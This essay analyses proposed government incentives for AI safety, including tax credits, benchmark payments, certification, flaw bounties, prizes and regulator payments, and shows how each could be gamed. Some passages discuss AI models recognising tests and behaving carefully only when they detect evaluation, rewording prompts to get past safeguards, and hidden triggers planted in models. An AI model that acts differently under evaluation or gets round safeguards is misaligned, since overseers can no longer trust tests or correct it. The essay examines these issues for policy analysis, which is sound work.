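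The explanation is also unclear about what the developer receives, because it describes the $10 million as both a tax credit and the "tax-exempt portion" of income. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal rate. If Congress chose the exemption, the gain from reclassifying would fall from $37.5 million to about $7.9 million.

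A credit on all spending creates a notch at the previous year's total. A developer that again spends $100 million gets nothing, but one that reports $101 million gets $25.25 million. Reclassifying all $50 million of product security at once would therefore be a mistake, because the developer would have to report more than $150 million the following year to get the credit again. By reclassifying $1 million each year instead, it could collect about $264 million over the credit's ten-year life without doing any new research. An honest developer that ran a one-off $50 million project would get nothing the year after, when its spending dropped back to $100 million.

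If the credit covered only the increase over the previous year's spending, the reclassification would pay $12.5 million once. But a rising baseline would weaken the incentive for real research. A developer that spends an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, then loses 25 cents next year because its baseline is a dollar higher. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, it gains about 2 cents. It could earn more by alternating its spending between $100 million and $150 million, which would pay $12.5 million every second year. Congress could permanently set the baseline at one year's spending, but AI companies grow so fast that nearly all of their spending would soon be above it.

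Even if nobody relabelled other work as safety research, much of the money could go to research that would have happened anyway. Suppose the developer would have raised its real safety spending to $140 million without the credit, and raises it to $150 million with the credit. The government pays $3.75 for each additional dollar of research if the credit covers all safety spending, and $1.25 if it covers only the increase over the developer's earlier spending.

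### Spending and staff

Several of the eight research areas cover work that developers must do to sell their products. Any company with business customers has to protect those customers' data, and "human-AI collaboration" could describe much of the work of designing a chatbot. Even the reclassified security work in the example may qualify, because the list includes protection against unauthorised access. The developer would be labelling its work accurately, unlike the firms in China's InnoCom programme that booked office costs as research, and an audit would confirm that the label was correct.

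Arbel considers the objection that companies could pass off capability research as safety research, and replies that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational" and would risk their reputations. This is a reasonable answer to diversion, but companies can also claim the subsidy by relabelling work they already do. The developer in the example carries on as before and earns $37.5 million by changing its accounting. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose attestations and audits, which would help most against false descriptions.

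A subsidy for safety staff would be no harder to game. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of safety researchers' salaries. At the 21 percent tax rate, this would save a company $42,000 a year on a $400,000 salary. A company could claim the deduction for other engineers by changing their job titles, which costs almost nothing, and many engineers do some safety work. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than potential benefits.

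### Test scores

A government could instead pay for results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. But *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on around half of safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and alignment, were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. If a government paid for improvements on these tests, a developer could collect the money by training a larger model it already planned to train.

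Some measures of safety would avoid this problem. Measures of bias, resistance to attackers who adapt, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) had fairly low correlations with capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the risk of helping to make weapons. Rewarding progress on those last two would at least not pay developers for scale alone.

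Other benchmarks have simpler faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. On one of them, R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" earns a score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe cases that the model catches. If a fraction *π* of the cases are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

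F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*),

so a score of 0.690 means that about 53 percent of the cases were unsafe. A developer paid by this score could beat real attempts at judgement with a model that made none.

The audit also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label matched less closely than those from capability benchmarks. The tests may still be well made, since a concept like safety may have several unrelated parts. But if a law named one benchmark, that choice would largely determine who got the money, and developers would have good reason to lobby over it.

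Models can also recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

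These results show that models can spot tests when asked, but not that they behave differently during them. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, but another found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An official who needed that assessment to approve a subsidy would have had no result to use.

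Paying for scores could make the problem worse. Developers would keep whatever training changes raised their scores, and some might do so by making a model behave carefully only when it detected a test. European carmakers knowingly prepared cars for the laboratory, but an AI developer could produce the same result without anyone intending to cheat.

### Certificates

Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for businesses and individuals who use certified AI services. A business that spent $10 million a year on a certified model would get $1 million back. Checking which model had done the work would be hard. A reseller could obtain a certificate for one model and quietly send some requests to a cheaper, uncertified one without changing the customer's bill. A developer could also sell to its own subsidiary and claim the credit on the sale. Shanghai's compute vouchers require an unrelated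 supplier to prevent this kind of abuse.

A certificate also applies only to the tested version, and developers update their models often. Testing every update would delay improvements, including safety fixes. If small updates were exempt, a developer could avoid testing a large change by splitting it into small updates.

Ball's legal protection for certified developers would be worth most to those whose customers do the most harm. A developer that expects to lose $500 million in lawsuits over misuse gains far more from it than one that expects to lose $5 million. The protection would also remove the threat of lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to prevent misuse, so the certification standards would have to make up for that loss. If developers could choose their certifier, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient. Ball would have the government oversee the certifiers, but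 officials would need some way to tell a good certifier from a bad one.

### Paid reports of flaws

Many software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, and a government could pay similar bounties for reports of flaws in AI systems. The best-documented warning about such bounties comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions.

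Curl ran its bounty from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to posts that its founder, Daniel Stenberg, published alongside *The pressure*. In earlier years more than 15 percent of reports described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did.

AI had made reports almost free to write. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI* that curl paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. A false report would be worth sending if it cost $1 to produce and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning $500. One convincing report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool.

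Stenberg tried several restrictions. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, so curl stopped paying for reports.

By April, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had gone. About twice as many reports were arriving as in 2025, and 15 to 16 percent of them described real flaws. Ending the bounty probably helped, but AI tools were also improving, and maintainers of many other projects described the same change. Bounties were also not the only cause of the junk. Ruby, Node and Rails paid them without a meaningful rise in reports, while a member of Stenberg's audience described a 600 percent increase at a project that had never paid anyone. The good reports still created a lot of work, and Stenberg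 later wrote that he spent almost every day checking and fixing the flaws people had found.

Google had the same problem on a larger scale. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The pause did not cover reports about its software supply chain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

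An entry fee might deter junk submissions without putting off many good researchers. A $10 fee would stop a sender with a 1% chance of winning $500, whose expected reward is $5, but would hardly matter to someone with a 50% chance. Nichols and Zeckhauser described this kind of sorting. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and some people with real findings would not pay.

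Bounties for flaws may be even harder to apply to AI systems than to ordinary software. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can reword it a hundred times and submit each version as a new flaw. A government that paid developers for each flaw they found in their own models would repeat the mistake of the Hanoi rat bounty, because developers could leave flaws in place and report them later.

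### Restrictions that would probably follow

No government has tried a safety credit, so its restrictions can only be inferred from those on other subsidies. The boundary between safety and capability work would be the hardest restriction to write. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which teaches the models to refuse dangerous requests and also makes them more useful to customers. If officials excluded all work that improved a product, the credit would pay only for safety methods that developers did not use. A test based on the main purpose of the work would favour companies that were good at describing their work as safety research. Officials could instead cover a fixed share of the cost of such work, such as half, which would be predictable but would pay for a lot of ordinary product development.

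Congress would also need rules for takeovers. A developer that bought a company with a $30 million safety team would report $30 million more in spending, although nobody had done any additional research. Adding the acquired team's past spending to the developer's baseline would prevent this, but it would require more records and lead to more disputes about what the team used to do.

The duty to publish would let outsiders check that research took place, and would spread useful methods to other developers. But some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon. If a developer is choosing between two equally valuable $10 million projects, only one of which is safe to publish, the credit biases the choice by making that project $2.5 million cheaper. Allowing redactions would reduce this bias, but it would also let a developer submit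 a paper with little in it, unless a reviewer with the right clearance read the full version. Even without redactions, a developer could use AI to turn routine engineering into papers at very little cost.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back credits after a serious safety failure. This would give a developer with $37.5 million at stake a reason to hide the failure. Exempting developers that reported their own failures would help but would also weaken the penalty. Taxing harmful AI directly raises similar difficulties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) assesses measurement problems and leakage, among other issues.

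The tax authority would have to judge all this with staff who, as Narotzki notes, may lack the technical knowledge. More paperwork would burden small companies most. Many of them make no profit, so they owe no tax for a credit to reduce. Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit in cash or sell it. Cash would reach real start-ups, but it would also attract companies with no real research, as Britain's research tax relief did.

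### The orphan drug credit

Supporters of a safety credit often cite the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. Arbel argues that drug companies had plenty of money and the credit changed where they spent it, as a safety credit is meant to do. By Arbel's account, the OpenAI safety team promised 20 percent of the company's computing power received only 1 to 2 percent.

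The number of approvals does not show how much the credit achieved, because other factors could also have raised it. The same law gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each approved use, which can be worth far more than a share of the trial costs, and advances in genetics made many rare diseases easier to treat. Congress cut the credit from 50 to 25 percent of clinical trial costs starting in 2018.

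Companies have also had reasons to game the definition of a rare disease, which is generally one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A company may try to present one subtype of a common disease as a separate rare disease. The Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, accepts this only if something about the drug makes it unsuitable for other patients with the common disease. Companies have also won orphan status for new uses of drugs that already sold widely, such as the arthritis drug Humira. Such awards are closer to windfalls than shams, because the trials are real and patients with the rare condition may benefit.

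The credit for rare-disease drugs still has better safeguards than an AI safety credit could have at first. The regulator has to recognise a drug as a treatment for a rare disease before its trial costs count. Trials produce patient records that an inspector can check, and the company cannot sell the drug for that disease unless it passes review. According to Narotzki's review, Eyal and Arbel conceded in their draft that AI safety has no comparable endpoint. They would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. The urgency may justify that, but broad categories also make relabelling easy, and companies would fight any later refinement that reduced their credits.

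### Grants, outside testing and prizes

The $37.5 million from the example would pay 150 researchers $250,000 each for a year. Grants can go to universities and charities, which owe little or no income tax, and officials can choose topics that companies neglect. Applicants can still relabel an existing project as AI safety, but a panel of specialists reads each proposal before any money goes out. The main disadvantage of grants is that outside researchers often lack access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them.

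Governments can also pay for testing. A draft House bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for a federal centre that evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is less than the $112.5 million in credits that three developers like the one in the example would together collect for one year of relabelling. Federal testers would also face models that recognise tests, but they would not benefit from a good result and could change the tests without telling developers.

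Prizes pay only for results, so relabelling other work as safety research earns nothing. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would create a temporary prize programme for priority AI research goals (congress.wiki, 2026). Prizes suit problems where the judges know the answer. For example, judges could plant hidden triggers in some models and reward the team that found the most. The winning method might still miss triggers that nobody had planted. Small teams would also need money to work on the problem before they won anything.

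Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game than tax credits, because a lab cannot consistently fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. This argument is more convincing for a medal, whose judges can examine the work, than for a leaderboard based on test scores.

### How to pay the inspectors

If private bodies certify AI companies, the government has to give those bodies a reason to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator. Before any government payment, a thorough regulator earns 1 unit less than a lax one because good tools and staff are expensive. In the paper's main example, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a lax one never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be, but the government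 can't tell which regulators are thorough.

The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
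|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because of the first row. When companies behave safely under a thorough regulator, it has nobody to catch and loses money. A larger bounty would not help, since the regulator would collect none of it. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, thoroughness pays in that row as long as the payment is greater than

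(*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²),

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of lax and thorough regulators before the payment, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a lax one catches an unsafe company. In the example, the payment only has to exceed 1.

The other rows show why some regulators stay lax even with the better incentive. If companies are safe out of habit, a lax regulator keeps the full payment and saves the cost of good tools, until companies notice and take risks again. If companies are unsafe regardless of regulation, even a thorough regulator misses too many of them to keep its payment. A payment above about 2.8 would make thoroughness worthwhile in that case too, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments lead to too much regulation where the risks are low.

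The argument applies less to ordinary bug bounties, because a flaw in a program stays there until someone fixes it, whereas a company can behave better while a regulator is watching.

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. They also assumed in the payoffs that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator missed. If it discovered only one in five, the payment in the example would have to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make thoroughness worthwhile. The government could discover more of them by retesting a random sample of certified systems, but it would still need its own skilled testers.
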